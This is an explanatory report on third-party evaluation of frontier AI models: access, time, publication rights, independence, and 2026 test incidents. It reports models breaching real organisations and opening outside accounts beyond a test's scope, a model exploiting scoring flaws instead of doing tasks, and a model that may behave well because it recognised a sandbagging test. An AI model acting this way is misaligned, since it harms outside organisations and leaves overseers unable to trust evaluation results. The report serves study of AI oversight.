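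The most persistent failure is that people read a listing as an endorsement, as many did with Companies House despite the notice on its website. California's law requires the auditor registry to state prominently that registration is not a recommendation by the state. But that warning will appear on the agency's website, while auditors must print their registration number on every advertisement for these audits. A customer may take the number as a sign of approval and never see the warning. The state could require auditors to print the warning next to the number.

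## Outside evaluation of AI developers so far

California's registry of AI auditors will not open until December 2027, but outside groups have been testing frontier models for several years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has let some of them examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and study what it does, for instance to see whether it could help a novice with dangerous biology or whether it deceives the people overseeing it.

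Some outside evaluation is closer to consultancy than to auditing. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says the purposes of such assessments include challenging a developer's safety claims with methods the outsiders choose and adding to the developer's own testing staff. A hospital that reads "tested by outside experts" learns little unless it knows which of these the experts did.

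### Time, access and permission to publish

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before releasing it in 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but got four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI was responsible for the short test, and because SecureBio published the figures, readers can give the result less weight.

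More time can change what an evaluation finds. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought an attacker could not use them. After more analysis it found a way to do so that worked about half the time. A team with four days might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were harmless. This account comes from OpenAI's own *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

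Evaluators have also gone beyond testing models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two people from METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days there and later received two more invitations, which brought the total to six days. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although their own report said these had much worse judgement than human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but these limits come from the investigators.)

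The contracts behind such work are rarely public, but OpenAI released excerpts from some of its own in November 2025. An assessor may publish its work for non-commercial research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Anything the assessor learns from an unreleased model is confidential, including its own results, and so are the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the findings. However, the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. An assessor that found a serious danger in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public before release.

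### What mature auditing has and AI evaluation lacks

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as they stood around the end of 2025 and compared them with the audits they would like to see.

| Feature | Usual practice at the time of the survey |
|---|---|
| Access | Mostly what any customer gets, and rarely a model's internals, training data or documentation |
| Time | A few weeks at most, and often days |
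| Scope | What a model can do and tends to do, with no known outside review of a company's safety culture |
| Monitoring | One-off tests of systems that keep changing |
| Reporting | Inconsistent, and some developers, such as Google DeepMind, do not name their evaluators |
| Coverage | Voluntary, with no known outside testing of Chinese models before release |

Evaluators also complained that some developers limited how many questions they could send, updated a model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when servers were busy. An evaluator who doesn't notice such a switch will attribute the weaker model's results to the stronger one.

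Probably only a few hundred people did this work. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

The survey found that outsiders mostly took measurements and seldom verified claims. One reason was that companies seldom claimed anything specific enough to verify. If a developer calls its safeguards "robust", an auditor can attack them and report how long they lasted, but she can't say whether the claim is true. She could check a more specific claim, such as that no more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests gets through. Greater access would not solve this problem, because the developer has to make a claim that could turn out to be false.

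Parts of the survey rest on the contributors' experience because little has been published. The survey also records exceptions to usual practice. Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and METR saw test results, descriptions of the safeguards and information about how Anthropic used the models. In a related analysis, METR also read an unredacted safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the sabotage review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels.

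Evaluators cannot fix most of the gaps in the table by being more careful, because the developer decides how long the test lasts and what the evaluator may see.

### When the tests reached real organisations

An outside test can be riskier than ordinary use of a model, because evaluators often switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. In 2026, several tests of hacking ability had effects outside their test environments. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company, operated most of those environments.

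| Models tested | Who ran the test | Why the models had internet access | Who noticed, and when | Developer's public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular | By mistake | Anthropic, in a review after 21 July of tests dating back to April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | By mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI's and another developer's | UK AISI | On purpose, for realism | UK AISI on 28 July, and it told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |

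Meta also disclosed an incident in early August. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular traced it to the same problem in its test environment that Anthropic had described.

Anthropic looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to a passage of its statement quoted by Willison (2026). Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

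Anthropic and Irregular both admit a part in this. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* says Anthropic set the targets and Irregular operated the test environment. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of what it called a misunderstanding with its partner. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular said its environments had "unintentionally" given the models internet access. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, Anthropic reports that neither company knew until extra monitoring revealed it.

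On these accounts, Irregular carries most of the responsibility for the open connection, since it ran the machines. Anthropic shares the blame because it apparently did not check the assurance it gave its models, and then took about three months or more to discover the earliest incident in its own records. This was a failure of the intermediary. It does not show that evaluation is hard, because anyone can test whether a computer is connected to the internet.

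The failure also spread, as failures of shared intermediaries do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all clients of Irregular, so one contractor's weaknesses affected three rivals at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that there were no "current open issues" and that the models had not broken out of a sealed environment. That is fair, but never sealing the environment reflects about as badly on a testing company as a breakout would. The open connection may also have affected some test results, because a model that can search the web might find answers that the tester thinks it worked out itself.

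UK AISI's case is more mixed. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but it did not tell them explicitly what they could use it for. In 19 cases, models went beyond the test by, for example, opening accounts with outside services. OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the 19 to its own model and the rest to another developer's. UK AISI noticed within three days of starting the test and contained the activity within about an hour, but took another six days to tell OpenAI. UK AISI was at fault for not giving explicit instructions and for notifying OpenAI late. Whether to allow internet access was a harder decision, because a test without it is safer but provides less evidence of what the model could do to a real target.

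Irregular paused the affected evaluations of OpenAI's models, and both companies promised to improve their practices. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with evaluators on the scope of risky tests and how quickly each side must report an incident, which suggests that the existing arrangements for both were inadequate.

### Models that recognise the test

Even careful evaluators face problems that a checklist would not solve. For example, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

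Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, when a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability in question or block the model's release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But Apollo also read the model's *reasoning traces*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In 52% of these runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its motives were being tested. It found no such signs in comparison runs.

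The good scores could mean that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to hide its abilities, or that it recognized the test and behaved accordingly. An evaluator can exclude the runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test, but this works only if enough others remain. If the model is suspicious in 52% of 1,000 runs and behaves well in the other 480, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.6% of runs where it isn't suspicious. If it is suspicious in 99% of the runs, only ten remain, and good behaviour in all ten is consistent, at the same confidence level, with a misbehaviour rate of up to 26%. Both figures assume that a model's suspicions always appear in its reasoning traces, which nobody can guarantee.

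Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of a longer-term goal. The two views are compatible because Mallen is describing today's models, while Selsam is describing a trend.

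Apollo did its job here. It would have failed its readers if it had published the perfect scores and left out the 52%.

### How to count a cheat

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had received credit for some tasks by exploiting a flaw in the test or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

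The lower number may understate what the model can do. A model that cheated might have been unable to do the task, or might have found an easier way to get the points, and the evaluator can't tell which from the result. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 25. It scores 75% if the cheats count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 71% (60 of 85) if the evaluator discards those tasks. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours, whether GPT-5.4 needed them would depend on the scoring rule.

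Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the evaluator has. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, letting models process 100 million *tokens* (the small pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the limit. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore tend to make models look safer than they are, because an evaluator with few resources will find less than a determined attacker could. A developer that restricts evaluators' access biases the results in its own favour, whether or not it intends to.

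These examples all appear in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which sets out what the company thinks evaluators should report. They should state whether an evaluation measures the most a model can do, compares several models or tests safeguards, and describe the tools and budget the model had. They should also explain how they looked for cheating, sandbagging, refusals, faulty questions, and answers the model had already seen in training. If performance was still improving when the budget ran out, they should call the result a lower bound.

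This advice is sensible, and an evaluator who ignored it would deserve criticism. OpenAI also says it has let METR and Apollo read reasoning traces since GPT-5, and nobody could have found the 52% without that access. It asks evaluators to run at least one version of each test through Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because customers are likely to use such a tool, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how others examine it.

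The playbook is mostly about what makes a result valid. It sets no minimum time for a test and doesn't discuss who may block a report's publication. An evaluator could follow all of it in a four-day test and still need OpenAI's approval to publish.

### Who depends on whom

Evaluators have been fairly open about the pressure this puts on them. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage a "cordial relationship" with AI companies, though it said it takes no other payment from them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators'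 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The evaluators she cites are unnamed, but her account fits METR's disclosure.

Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, so an evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it audits. Jefferson Public Radio says Anthropic supports paying evaluators from a common pool. That would protect their income after a critical report, but it would not restore their access to models if the developer withdrew it.

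On 18 September 2026 evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what outsiders working inside AI companies should have:

1. Independence from the company. It should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
2. Company for the evaluator. Several organisations with different expertise should take part and be able to say where they disagree.
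3. The right to publish methods and findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unwelcome conclusion.
5. The same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customers' data.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200. Its conditions would change current practice considerably. For example, Anthropic had just chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator with employee-like access, but Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. If that business is significant, the letter's first condition would rule Accenture out. NPR notes that neither company's press release mentioned the possible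 conflict.

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the letter's organisers in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which argues that the forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through shared donors and staff who move between them. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists gaps in AEF-1. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

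The point about job offers is easy to accept and to fix, and California's law on AI auditors has fixed it. The point about past employment is harder to act on, because many people learn how frontier models work at AI companies, and a rule excluding everyone who had worked at one would leave few competent evaluators. Ties like these give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't prove that any particular report was lenient. Bak-Coleman's most troubling objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. Evaluators can disclose that pressure, as METR did, but only someone with power over the developer can remove it.

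OpenAI gave its most concrete reply on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research groups that study how models work and behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access can include source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, a great improvement on SecureBio's four days.

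The agreements still fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its voluntary decision to work with them, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

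Apollo's publication terms are clearer than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can know that something is missing.
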